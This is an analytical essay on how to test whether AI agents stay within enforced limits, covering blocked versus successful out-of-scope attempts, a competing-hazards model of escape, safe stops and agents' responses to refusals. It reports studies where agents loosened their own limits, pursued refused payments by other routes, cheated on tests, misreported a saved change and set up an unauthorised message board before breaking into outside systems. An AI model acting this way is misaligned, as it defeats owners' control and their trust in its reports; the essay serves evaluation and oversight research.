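*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' activity on Moltbook before and after several changes to the site's rules and instructions. On 8 February 2026, Moltbook limited agents in their first 24 hours to three posts, 20 comments and one new community. The table compares new agents in the week before the limit with those in the week after.

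| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| New agents | 24,478 | 68,629 |
| Average actions on the first day | 32.91 | 3.96 |
| Average posts on the first day | 3.78 | 3.57 |

Total actions fell by 88%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the cap. Almost all of the fall was in actions other than posting, mainly comments, which dropped from about 29 per agent to 0.4.

A cap alone does not explain these numbers well. The average number of posts stayed above the limit of three, so either some agents got past the limit or the study included agents whose first 24 hours were already over. Comments fell far below the 20 that the rule allowed.

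Several other things changed at the same time. The number of new agents nearly tripled, and they may have been a different kind of agent, such as ones set up to post in bulk. Three days before the cap, Moltbook had told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. In the week before the cap, comments across the site peaked at an exceptional 2.2 million in a single day, but by 11 and 12 February there were fewer than 10,000 a day. New agents' first-day comments totalled at most about 713,000 in the entire week before the cap, so most of the comments on the peak day came from activity that the cap would not have covered, and something else must have caused much of the decline.

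The study has no comparison group, but established agents could serve as one. If their comments fell as steeply as the newcomers' did, the cap was probably not the main cause. Randomly choosing which new agents to limit would give a clearer answer.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude more broadly from six such changes that agents respond to hard constraints and ignore soft guidance, but their own results fit this poorly. They count a 48% drop in daily posts as the effect of a hard constraint, but the drop followed a rewrite of the instructions that included the sentence "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". That sentence is guidance, and it worked only insofar as the agents followed it. An enforced limit of 100 comments a day had no visible effect. The study does suggest that an organisation can change the behaviour of many agents at once by editing a shared file, but it provides little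 evidence on whether enforced limits work better than instructions.

### Which parts can become standard tests

Critics object that studies of people and organisations are slow and hard to repeat. Biyani and colleagues could run 63,000 evaluations of seven models using the same requests, while fieldwork follows one laboratory for months, during which the products change. Such studies are therefore unsuitable for ranking models. But they can show what a quick test should measure, and several parts of them can then become routine.

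Planted-error trials are the easiest to standardise because different organisations can use the same tasks, errors, error rate and shift length, although they need enough overseers to average out differences between people. A checklist of permissions is quicker. For each new version of a product, a tester can withdraw each permission during a run, reopen an old session to see whether it has returned, and reject an action to see whether it still happens. Incident databases could add the fields that Wang and colleagues found missing.

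An organisation can also hold a stop drill. A tester causes a harmless fault without warning and records when someone notices it, when that person reaches someone with authority and when the agent halts. Recording each time separately shows where the delay arises. Results may be very different at night than during office hours.

Srivastava proposes recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on, so that after a change, only the evidence that relies on the changed part has to be collected again. A new model would require another planted-error trial, since its mistakes may look different. A measurement of how long it takes to reach an authorised person would remain valid until the staff, the alerts or the rules about authority changed.

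Expert judgement is harder to standardise. The biologists recognised the agent's shortcut because they knew that their laboratory averages each fly separately, and a general test would not include that rule. People may also not use the authority they formally have. A company can list a junior employee among those allowed to halt an agent, but only an unannounced drill or a real incident will show whether she would halt a profitable one at night without calling her manager first.

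## Whether an absence of violations shows that enforcement held

Suppose the shop owner withdraws the complaints agent's permission to send mail, and a week later the mail log shows that nothing has gone out. The log would look the same whether the agent tried to send forty times and the harness blocked every attempt, or the agent never tried. If it never tried, nobody knows whether the harness would have stopped it.

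The owner can't judge enforcement from a count of violations, because the count doesn't show whether the block worked when the agent tried to send. It also doesn't show how often the agent tried, which the owner needs to know to judge the agent's willingness to yield.

### A test that counts attempts and violations separately

In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied agents that can change their own settings. Some settings add abilities, while others limit the agent, for example by controlling which folders it may write to or who may send it messages. Hossain and Mahmud added a check that refuses changes to six of these limits.

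They wrote 18 requests. In six indirect requests, the user asked for a result that the agent could most easily reach by loosening a limit the user hadn't mentioned. Six others asked directly for a limit to be loosened, and the last six asked for legitimate changes that should succeed.

Before calling any model, the researchers confirmed that each forbidden change could be saved with the check off. Otherwise, the absence of a change that was impossible anyway would look like restraint by the agent. During the runs, they counted attempts from the commands the settings tool received and violations from the saved file. They did not rely on the agent's account, and in one run the agent told the user that it could not make a change it had just saved.

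The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, with 36 runs of each kind of request.

| Protection | Indirect requests: attempted / saved | Direct requests: attempted / saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 8 | 17 / 17 |
| Instruction naming the forbidden settings | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Instruction describing the forbidden effects | 0 / 0 | 19 / 19 |
| Enforced check | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |

On indirect requests, there were no violations with either the instruction about effects or the enforced check. But the agent made no attempts with the instruction, and three failed attempts with the check. On direct requests, the instruction let 19 changes through, while the check blocked 23. A tester who used only indirect requests and counted only saved changes would have judged the two protections equally good.

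Across two models and two versions of the check, the agents attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 runs, and none of these changes was saved. Only those 65 runs provide evidence that enforcement held, because the check had nothing to block in the other 102. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a rule of thumb that if an event never occurs in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. For 65 trials, that is 4.6%. Using all 167 runs would give 1.8%, which is too optimistic. The 4.6% limit also assumes that the attempts were independent, which they may not be, because they came from repeated runs of twelve requests.

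In an earlier test of the same software, agents read six web pages containing hostile instructions. No forbidden action took effect in any of three rounds, but the agents never attempted one, so the rule of thumb gives no upper limit.

An agent may also fail to attempt a violation because it doesn't know how. The small model Llama 3.2 3B twice tried to change a setting that did not exist, so Hossain and Mahmud attribute its low rate on indirect requests to difficulty finding the right setting. A more capable successor might find it.

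In all these runs, a fault in the harness meant that, from the second model call onward, the user's message appeared after the actions the agent had taken in response to it. The researchers later fixed the fault but had not repeated the measurements, so some of the counts may change.

### The competing-hazards model

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a mathematical account of how attempts turn into violations. It treats a run as a series of steps, such as tool calls, up to a budget of *K* steps. One of five things happens at each step:

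- **Completion.** The agent finishes the task within its limits.
- **Safe stop.** The agent reports that it cannot go on, or hands the task to a person, and does nothing more.
- **Escape.** An out-of-scope action takes effect.
- **Blocked attempt.** The agent tries something out of scope, but the boundary holds.
- **Ordinary continuation.** The agent carries on working within its limits.

Completion, a safe stop and an escape are competing events because each ends the run and so rules out the others. The run continues after a blocked attempt. If it is still going after *K* steps, the model treats its outcome as unknown rather than as a failure.

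A hazard is the probability that a particular ending occurs at a given step, provided the run has lasted that long. The escape hazard is

*e* = *ab*

where *a* is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt at that step, and *b* is the boundary yield, the probability that the attempt takes effect. If the complaints agent tries to send at 10% of steps and the block always works, *e* = 0.1 × 0 = 0. If it never tries and there is no block, *e* = 0 × 1 = 0.

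A test that records blocked attempts can distinguish these cases. Suppose that in 1,000 steps the harness blocks 30 attempts and 10 others take effect. Then the attempt rate, *a*, is 40/1,000, or 4%, and the share of attempts that take effect, *b*, is 10/40, or 25%. A test that recorded only the 10 escapes would show that *e* is 1%, but the result would be the same if the agent had made only 10 attempts and none had been blocked.

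The chance of an escape grows with the number of steps. Let *s* be the hazard of completion, *g* the hazard of a safe stop, and *h* = *s* + *g* + *e* the chance that the run ends at a given step. If the hazards stay constant, the probability that the agent has escaped by step *K* is

*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

The fraction *e*/*h* is the share of endings that are escapes, and the part in square brackets is the probability that the run has ended by step *K*.

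Bouke works through two cases with ten steps and no safe stops. In the first, *e* and *s* are both 0.01, so *h* is 0.02 and *F*(10) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) = 0.092. In the second, both are 0.10, so *h* is 0.20 and *F*(10) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.446. Given unlimited steps, both agents would escape half the time. After ten steps, 82% of the first agent's runs are still going, compared with 11% of the second's, so a tester who reported only the escapes could conclude that the first agent is safe when it is only slower to escape.

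Safe stops reduce escapes even when the escape hazard stays the same. If the second agent also stops safely with probability 0.10 at each step, *F*(10) falls from 0.446 to 0.324. Safe stops matter most when the task is impossible within the limits, because *s* is then zero. An agent that can neither finish nor stop will eventually escape if its escape hazard stays above zero.

The formula also gives the number of steps an owner can allow. To keep the probability of escape at or below 5%, the first agent may take five steps. The second may take none, since its first step carries a 10% risk. This calculation assumes that hazards stay constant, but real hazards probably change during a run, so the limit may be inaccurate.

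### Why the product does not separate the agent from its environment

Bouke warns that *a* and *b* each depend on both the agent and the harness. The available tools, error messages and earlier refusals affect what the agent tries, and the boundary yield depends on which action the agent chooses. Since a blocked agent may try another route, halving *b* for one route may not halve the number of escapes.

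*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a refusal's wording can affect the number of blocked calls. Its software checks each tool call against a formal policy before the call runs. Five Qwen models carried out customer-service tasks, once with bare refusals and once with refusals that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Blocked calls fell from 983 with bare refusals to 719 with the more detailed ones, although the models and the policy were the same. The models did each task only once per condition, so some of the difference may be chance.

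Ray (2026) argues mathematically in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, runs without blocking may not show what would happen with blocking.

Rates of attempted and completed violations are easy to misread when they come from separate runs. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave agents a banking task with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one version the software blocked forbidden transfers, and in the other it recorded them but let them through. On tasks that required arithmetic, an older model, Llama 3.1, attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs in the first version and completed one in 41% of runs in the second. Bouke treats these figures as the attempt rate *a* and the completion rate *ab* from the same runs, which would mean the boundary let through 50% of attempts.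 But the block always applied in the first version and never did in the second, so no boundary in the experiment was designed to let through half of the attempts.

### What existing tests and incident reports leave out

Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agents and 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026 to see whether they recorded the information needed for the model.

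| What the evaluation did | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Recorded out-of-scope effects or broken task specifications | 87 |
| Treated safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Did both | 20 |
| Scored blocked attempts separately from effects | 11 |
| Merged an exhausted budget with failure | 79 |

The 87 evaluations had a category for violations, but the agents they tested may not have committed any. None of the 102 evaluations released everything needed to estimate all the hazards.

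When an evaluation doesn't record safe stops, it is hard to tell why violations fall. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their specifications, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of tasks, but on 9% when it could flag a task for a person. The benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so the drop could reflect safe stops, a general change in how the model approached the tasks, or both.

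If an evaluation counts an exhausted budget as a failure, an agent that was still looking for a way around a limit when time ran out gets the same score as one that finished with a wrong answer. The score hides that the first agent, unlike the second, might have escaped with more time.

An out-of-scope action took effect in 20 of the 22 incidents. According to thirteen of the reports, the agent carried on when it should have stopped, and five others contain no information about stopping. In one of the remaining incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error made the command fail, and it tried to give up seven more times. A count of completed safe stops would be zero for this agent, even though it repeatedly tried to stop. The opposite mistake is to credit an agent with restraint when it had no means to act.

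Incident reports are also a poor source for *a* and *b*, because they describe the attempt that succeeded and seldom say how many failed.

The audit's broad findings are more reliable than its exact counts. A second coder checked 30 evaluations and agreed with the first in 90% of cases on whether they recorded violations. Agreement was 73% to 77% on whether they distinguished blocked attempts or exhausted budgets. The 79 also includes evaluations that did not mention the distinction. Resolving every unclear case in the evaluations' favour would raise the number with both violations and safe stops from 20 to 27, which is still only about a quarter.

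Newer benchmarks have begun to record more than whether a violation occurred. *BARC-Bench* (2026) classifies runs as safe completions, deferrals to the user or unsafe actions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) scores whether coding agents end a blocked task appropriately, and counts unsafe requests even if the software rejects them.

### A minimum reporting standard

Bouke turns the omissions into a list of what tests and incident reports should include. An evaluation should:

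- state what counts as one step, how many steps the agent may take and whether the agent knows this limit
- record safe stops separately from failures
- report the share of runs that exhausted their budget
- distinguish blocked out-of-scope attempts from those that took effect
- release step-by-step records, or at least the number of each kind of event at each step.

An incident report should state whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits and whether it had a way to stop. If it did not stop, the report should say whether it tried to. The report should also state what weakness let the action through, how many agents were involved, what channels they shared, if any, and when the event happened, was detected and was disclosed.

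Most of this information should already be in the harness's logs. Deciding what to count is harder, and the 102 evaluations used 17 different units. When the agents in Sankar and colleagues' experiment received bare refusals, they made 983 blocked calls but tried only 620 distinct actions, because they often repeated the same one. Many blocked calls were also mistakes, such as calling a tool that only the customer could use. Evaluators therefore need to categorize attempts before using the count to measure disobedience.

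To show whether enforcement held, an evaluation needs to record both attempts and their effects. *RecreationWorld* (2026) counts forbidden operations by computer-using agents whether they succeed, fail or are blocked, and cautions that the totals don't show that any boundary was bypassed.

### Lost limits and available opportunities

Zero violations may also mean that the agent had no opportunity to break a rule. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested this in simulated office and technical work by independently varying whether the agent was under pressure, whether it could still see its limits, and whether a forbidden action was available. The harness hid the limits by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary that kept the goal but left out the prohibitions. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed.

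Five models did six kinds of task five times under each of the eight combinations, for 1,200 runs. The table shows how often a forbidden action took effect, with both levels of pressure combined.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits visible** | 0% | 9.3% |
| **Limits lost** | 0% | 55.0% |

When agents lost sight of their limits, the violation rate rose by 45.7 percentage points if they had an opportunity to break them and did not change if they had none. Pressure raised the overall rate by only 3.2 points. A tester who saw only the lower left cell, where agents had lost sight of the limits but had nothing forbidden to do, would find no violations, even though these agents broke their limits more than half the time once they had the chance.

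The researchers then tried ten new kinds of task in which the agents were under pressure, could no longer see their original limits, and had a forbidden action available. Violations occurred in 62% of 250 runs. When the agents could see their limits throughout, the rate fell to zero, although the forbidden action still worked. This zero shows that the agents held back, and the zeros in the table's left column were guaranteed, so neither result shows that a block would hold.

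In four of the ten kinds of task, chosen because violations were common, a summary that preserved the limits also led to no violations, while one that omitted them led to violations in 87% of runs. Shortening the conversation therefore did not cause the violations by itself.

The agents whose instructions no longer included the limits could not see that the action was forbidden, so these rates measure how agents act on incomplete instructions more than how willing they are to defy an owner. In one mailbox task, the owner had told the agent to delete nothing and wait for confirmation. The summary left out that instruction, and the agent deleted three messages, much as Summer Yue's agent did.

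*Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that, in 840 runs of office tasks, two GPT-5.6 models never used a forbidden tool that would have completed an otherwise impossible item. The 95% upper limit on the rate of use was 3.5% or 5.2%, depending on the group of runs. This result needs similar care, because the agent learned in only 30 runs, while it could still use the tool, that doing so would count towards its target. For those runs alone, the upper limit is about 9.5%. The figures also cover only calls that the environment accepted, so they do not rule out rejected attempts.

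### Whether blocked attempts matter

Supporters of outside enforcement can reply that an agent's attempts harm its owner only if they have effects. If no customer receives an unauthorised refund, it hardly matters how often the agent tried to issue one. Ying and colleagues take this position when they define loss of control as requiring an external effect, which excludes blocked attempts.

Evidence that enforcement held can also come from a proof rather than a count of violations. Sankar and colleagues used a proof checker to prove that their software allows a tool call only if the written policy permits it. None of the 1,702 calls it stopped took effect, while agents without it made at least 33 forbidden changes. The proof does not depend on how the agent behaves, but it assumes that every consequential call passes through the check and that the policy forbids everything it should. In a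 separate security test, attacks that did harm through the agent's written reply still succeeded in 30% of customer-service and travel runs, because the software checks only tool calls.

Those who study the agent's behaviour answer that blocked attempts still matter because boundaries change. An owner adds a tool, moves the agent to another harness or makes a configuration error, and an attempt that used to fail now succeeds. In 19 of Bouke's 22 incidents, agents could reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agent's tendency to make such attempts then determines how much harm follows, and a test that ignored blocked attempts would have given no warning of it.

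This tendency may also vary greatly with the task. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, they set up an unauthorised message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that evaluation, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An agent that makes no out-of-scope attempts on ordinary work may therefore still make them on tasks it cannot finish.

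The enforcers' reply succeeds only if someone has tested the block. Chemical plants face the same problem with emergency shutdown systems. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that such a system can develop a dangerous fault that goes unnoticed in normal operation. Operators therefore test it deliberately. The probes that Davidovich and colleagues ran in Boundary-Bench served the same purpose. Under the strictest policy, only a third of the runs recorded a blocked action, so without the probes the rest would have been little evidence that the restrictions worked.

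An owner can judge enforcement by testing the block directly, without waiting for the agent to misbehave. But direct tests don't show what the agent would do if the block failed. A shutdown test such as ShutdownMod doesn't show this either, because it measures only the agent's response to a request to stop.

### Data that could settle the dispute

The disagreement about blocked attempts is partly empirical. Bouke proposes fixing the boundary yield by design, which a tester can do by running the same tasks in a simulated system with the block on and with it off. If agents that make more blocked attempts also commit more violations when the block is off, blocked attempts are a useful warning. If the two are unrelated, owners can largely ignore blocked attempts and concentrate on the block. Some of the tasks should be impossible to complete within the limits, because agents seem most likely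 to look for a way around the limits on those tasks.

Testing enforcement requires data on attempted violations. By the rule of thumb, showing that the boundary yield is below 1% takes about 300 independent attempts without an escape. If agents attempt a violation in 39% of runs, as they did with Hossain and Mahmud's check in place, a tester needs about 770 runs. If they do so in 1% of runs, the tester needs about 30,000. Sending the forbidden requests directly takes much less effort, but it covers only the routes the tester has thought of, and the agents' own attempts may reveal others.

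## How to tell good adaptation from evasion

Suppose the complaints agent tries to issue a refund and the attempt fails. If the payment service is briefly down, the owner wants the agent to try again or use the shop's backup service. If the owner has refused the refund, either step would be disobedient. A test that scores only completion gives full credit in both cases, because the customer gets the money.

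People who care most about useful work after an intervention tend to praise an agent that finds another way to finish, while people who define control as willingness to yield may call the same behaviour evasion. Which description fits depends on whether the owner refused the method or the goal. An owner who refuses a method, such as replying from a personal e-mail account, usually welcomes a different one, but an owner who refuses the goal does not want the agent to reach it by any method.

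An agent can score well on task completion while often behaving badly. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) took computer tasks that an agent could already do and changed the surroundings so that careless work would cause damage, while leaving a safe way to finish. In one task, the agent has to clear the YouTube history from a browser without deleting the history from other sites. The agent reached the stated goal in all 45 tasks but broke at least one of the added constraints in 17 of them.

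Tests of how agents recover from faults can have the same problem. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, point to a benchmark that counts switching to an equivalent tool after an access error as the correct response. That is right if the error is a fault and wrong if it is a refusal. They propose measuring "discrimination", which compares the two cases:

Discrimination = switch rate after a fault − switch rate after a refusal

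An agent that switches after 85% of faults and 5% of refusals scores 80 points, the difference between the two rates. Agents that always switch and agents that never switch both score zero, so a tester should report both rates as well as the difference.

### Five responses to a refusal

Suppose the owner refuses a £30 refund to one customer while the agent still has twenty other complaints to answer. The agent's response can take five forms:

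| Response | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted recovery** | The agent completes the permitted part of the task. | It sends the customer an apology without a refund and answers the other complaints. |
| **Repeated request** | The agent asks for the same action again. | It submits the same refund a minute later. |
| **Safe stop** | The agent reports that it cannot go on within its limits and does nothing more. | Once only this complaint is left, it tells the owner that it cannot settle it without a refund. |
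| **Abandonment** | The agent gives up permitted work that it could have done. | It leaves the other twenty complaints unanswered. |
| **Pursuit of the refused effect** | The agent tries to bring about what the owner refused in another way. | It tries to give the customer the same £30 as a "goodwill payment". |

A single run can contain several of these behaviors. An agent might repeat its request twice and then recover, so a tester should record each action after the refusal as well as how the run ended. The tester should count pursuit even if the harness blocks it.

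Repeating a request is sometimes reasonable. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that distinguishes a refusal from an approval request that ended without an answer, for example because the user closed the chat. In the second case, the harness tells the agent that nobody refused the action and that it may ask again. An agent may also reasonably repeat a request when it has new information. Repetition becomes a problem when the owner has answered and nothing has changed.

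The timing of an agent's stop helps distinguish a safe stop from abandoning the task. *Knowing When to Stop* tests this with ImpasseBench, a set of software repair tasks with twelve kinds of added obstacle. Some obstacles clear if the agent tries again, while others need outside help. For each kind, the benchmark defines in advance what evidence should convince an agent that it needs help. An agent stops too early if it hands over the task before it has this evidence, and persists too long if it keeps going long after.

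Eight models produced 19,371 runs. When the obstacle required outside help, 98.6% of runs found enough evidence to show this, usually within about the first ten of the 80 permitted steps. Even so, 34.0% of the runs used all 80 steps. Adding a tool for asking a person for help reduced that share to 6.7%, though it also led to a few premature handovers. An agent may therefore persist partly because it lacks an acceptable way to stop. The obstacles were technical conditions rather than decisions by an owner, so the rates may differ after a real refusal.

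### Pairing permitted and forbidden actions

A system can avoid every forbidden action by blocking everything. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of agents that handle protected records, and it pairs each forbidden use of a record with a permitted use that the task requires. The system passes only if it prevents the forbidden use and completes the permitted one, so a system that blocks everything fails.

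For each pair, *D* is 1 if the forbidden use takes effect and 0 if it does not. *A* is 1 if the permitted use is completed and 0 otherwise. The joint score is

*C* = (1 − *D*) × *A*

*C* is 0 for a system that blocks everything, because *D* and *A* are both 0, and for a system that allows everything, because both are 1.

Testers have to calculate *C* for each pair before averaging. Suppose a system blocks both uses in half the pairs and allows both in the other half. It prevents 50% of forbidden uses and completes 50% of permitted ones. Multiplying these averages would give 25%, although the system handled no pair correctly.

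Testers can form a pair in two ways. They can run the same scenario twice with opposite permissions to see whether the system responds when the owner changes a permission. Or they can put two similar records with opposite permissions into one run to see whether the system can tell the records apart. In the shop, for example, the agent might be allowed to give a courier one customer's address but not another's.

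A reviewer that recognised only the type of information, such as "this is an address", withheld most of the forbidden values but never got a whole pair right, because it withheld the permitted values too. The joint score rose to about 99% after the researchers linked each permission to a particular record and enforced it in software. The scenarios were constructed, and the check on forbidden disclosures could detect only exact copies.

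Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a permission changes after an agent has prepared an action. With a single attempt at repair, the system blocked the outdated action but did not produce the one that the new policy allowed. When it reread the current policy, it did both. This matters when an owner changes a limit halfway through a task, because the agent still needs a new plan after the old one is rejected.

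A separate experiment shows why the permitted action needs its own measurement. In 24 tool-use tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a software check reduced the number of runs with the targeted forbidden action from 21 to zero. The number of runs with exactly the required legitimate action stayed at five, but the benchmark's usefulness score rose from 9 successes to 21. At least part of that increase came from preventing forbidden side effects, which were scored as task failures.

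Because *D* counts only forbidden uses that take effect, paired scoring leaves out blocked attempts, which a test of adaptation has to record separately.

### Explaining the refusal

Two experiments tested whether agents respond better when the system explains why it refused an action. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used software that checks each action against fixed rules, including a rule that the action must fit the user's request. They chose 70 cases that had led to refusals and ran them with three kinds of response: a reason, only the message "Tool call denied", and no message. All the cases used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and included hostile text meant to divert the agent from the user's task.

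| | Reason | Bare refusal | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task completed, all 70 cases | 42 | 37 | 35 |
| User's task completed, cases with a refusal | 50% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| At least two refusals, cases with a refusal | 56% | 70% | 77% |

The agent recovered in 50% of cases with reasons and 32.5% with a bare refusal, but chance could explain the gap. The agent did not meet a refusal in every rerun, and the percentages imply 40 cases with a bare refusal, 43 with no message, and 16, 32 or 48 with reasons. Depending on which of those three counts is right, a standard test gives a *p*-value between about 0.10 and 0.22. This means that if reasons made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 10% to 22% of such experiments.

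Sankar and colleagues used their policy checker, LeanGuard, to compare bare and explained refusals in a larger sample of five models and 278 tasks. They counted a recovery when the agent met the missing requirement, for example by getting the customer's confirmation, and then carried out the refused action. Recoveries rose from 34 of 620 refused actions (5.5%) with bare refusals to 48 of 526 (9.1%) with explained ones (*p* = 0.02).

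Overall task success rose from 68.9% with bare refusals to 70.9% with explanations, or about 28 more successes in 1,390 runs (*p* = 0.13). Four models improved, while the largest one fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The explanations probably did not cause that fall. Of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare refusals, 35 involved no refusal in the run with explanations.

The recovery rates from the two experiments are not comparable. MetaPermit's rate counts runs in which the agent finished the user's task by any permitted route, while LeanGuard's counts individual refused actions that later became permissible. Many refused actions should never become permissible, such as a refund to someone who bought nothing, so a low LeanGuard rate can be a good sign.

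Explanations probably reduce wasted attempts, since repeated refusals became less common in both experiments. The evidence that explanations help agents recover is weaker, and the results do not establish a gain in overall success. Reliably detecting a two-point gain would require roughly 8,000 runs per condition with separate sets of tasks, though running the same tasks under both conditions can reduce that number.

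Wording can also affect whether an agent stops. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that whether agents abstained from answering depended on how a search tool worded its refusal. Lian and colleagues found that some additions to a refusal make agents more likely to pursue the refused effect. A test of explanations should therefore count attempts to pursue the refused effect as well as recovery, because a message that increases both may leave the owner worse off.

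### Why recovery rates are hard to compare

A recovery rate usually covers only the runs in which the agent encountered a refusal. The agent and its controls affect which runs those are, so two systems can have different rates because they encountered refusals in different situations.

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran the same tasks with six sets of controls, for 12 runs each. They counted a run as recovered if the agent completed the task after a refusal and their checks detected no harm.

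| Controls | Runs with a refusal | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Check on proposed actions | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Restricted environment | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Both, with approved uploads | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Both, with approved uploads and a content check | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Both, with approved uploads and a history rule | 8 | 4 | 50% |

Agents recovered four times under each of the last four sets of controls, on the same kinds of task. The two rates of 50% are lower because those controls also refused actions in four runs of a task that required an upload. No upload was possible in the restricted environment, so the best an agent could do was stop safely, which the recovery rate counts as a failure.

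In an earlier set of runs, Singh and Srinivasa found that agents completed the user's task in all 24 runs where a hostile instruction had led to a refusal, but in neither of the two where the controls blocked a legitimate upload. The user's task included the upload but did not require the hostile steps. A system that mostly blocks unnecessary actions will therefore have a high recovery rate even if its agent adapts poorly.

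This selection effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each handle the same 100 complaints under a ban on refunds. Sixty do not call for a refund, 30 might but could be settled just as well with a replacement, and ten are hard to settle without a refund.

Agent A reads the rule and immediately offers replacements for the 30 easier complaints. It is refused only on the ten hard ones, and settles three of them by other permitted means. Agent B asks for a refund in all 40 cases. After the refusals, it settles 24 of the 30 easier complaints and three of the hard ones. Both agents settle all of the other 60 complaints.

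| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints with a refusal | 10 | 40 |
| Settled after a refusal | 3 | 27 |
| Recovery rate | 30% | 67.5% |
| Complaints settled, out of 100 | 93 | 87 |

Agent B's recovery rate is more than twice Agent A's, but Agent B settles fewer complaints. The recovery rate gives Agent A no credit for the 30 refusals it avoided.

The same problem affects the experiments on explanations. In LeanGuard, explanations reduced the number of refused actions, which raises the recovery rate even if the number of recoveries stays the same. Both conditions covered the same 1,390 combinations of model and task, so we can also compare the number of recoveries directly (34 and 48). If we treat the recoveries as independent, the *p*-value for that difference is about 0.15, so the evidence is weaker than the reported 0.02 suggests.

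A tester can avoid the problem by reporting how much permitted work each agent completes across all runs, including those without a refusal. To measure recovery itself, the tester can impose the same refusal at the same point in the same task for every agent. Safe stops need a separate score when a task has no permitted solution.

### Who decides whether a new route is acceptable

Suppose the agent responds to the refused refund by offering the customer a £30 voucher. This may be a good solution if the owner refused because cash was short, but if the owner refused because the complaint seemed dishonest, the voucher is just another way of paying the customer. The agent's action is the same in both cases, so someone has to decide what the refusal covered.

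**Rules over effects** specify which results the agent must not bring about, whatever tool it uses. In one of Lian and colleagues' defences, the harness records each effect it has refused and blocks later actions that would produce it. The defence also removed from refusal messages any wording suited only to faults. In tests with four models, no refused high-risk effect occurred, and agents still recovered from 82% of technical faults, compared with 83% without the defence. A language-model guard stopped most attempts at a refused effect, but it also blocked most legitimate recoveries. The same action can be right after a fault and wrong after a refusal, and the harness reliably records which one occurred.

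Rules can also identify acceptable alternatives. Sankar and colleagues wrote software that looks for a small change to make a refused action permissible, using a list of changes they considered faithful to the user's intent. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong detail in the request. In 64 of these, the change was to refund the order's original payment method. The agents never saw these suggestions, so the result does not show whether seeing them would have helped.

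But how well a rule works depends on how clearly it defines the effect. If the rule forbids "payments to this customer", it is unclear whether the voucher is allowed. A rule against "any compensation" clearly forbids the voucher, but only the owner knows whether they meant to forbid it.

**Human graders** can judge cases that nobody anticipated, if they have the relevant knowledge. For *OSGuard*, people saw the original request, the screen and the proposed action, and labelled 324 actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. This information is often enough to recognise an obvious mistake, but not to judge the voucher case, because it doesn't include the owner's reason for refusing. Someone who knows that reason can judge better, but is harder to find and may favour a product they like, so graders should not know which agent they are assessing.

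**Model graders** are cheaper, but they have trouble with the cases that matter most here. The best model that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with the human labels on 79.9% of all actions, but on only 50% of the 58 actions from tasks with added constraints. When the researchers used this model to approve actions during the 45 tasks, runs that broke a constraint fell only from 17 to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28. Newer models may do better, but a tester would have to show this on actions that look helpful but break a limit.

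A model grader can also miss evidence available to other software. Sankar and colleagues used one of the five models they tested as the judge, so it graded its own runs as well as the others'. When they audited 88 runs the judge had flagged, they found 18 cases where it had flagged the agent for turning on mobile roaming, even though the rules allowed this because the customer's phone was abroad.

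The most reliable method is to decide what a refusal means before the run. The owner, or a tester acting as the owner, writes down the refused effect, some acceptable alternatives and whether the agent may ask about others. Software can then check the listed effects, and people can judge any route the list does not cover. A model can help find such cases, provided the tester reports how often it agrees with people on a sample. If the agent asks whether an unlisted alternative, such as a voucher, would be acceptable, the tester should not count this as a repeated request, because the owner has not yet answered it.

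## Whether a test shows what the intervention itself changes

People usually interrupt an agent because something is already going wrong, so interrupted runs tend to end worse than uninterrupted ones, even when interrupting helps.

Suppose that, out of 100 runs of the complaints agent, an employee interrupted 30 that were in serious trouble. Of those 30 runs, 12 (40%) ended well, compared with 56 of the other 70 (80%). If runs in that much trouble end well only 20% of the time when nobody steps in, just six of the 30 would have succeeded without her. Her interruptions would then have doubled the number of successes among those runs, even though comparing them with the other 70 makes it look as if she halved the success rate.

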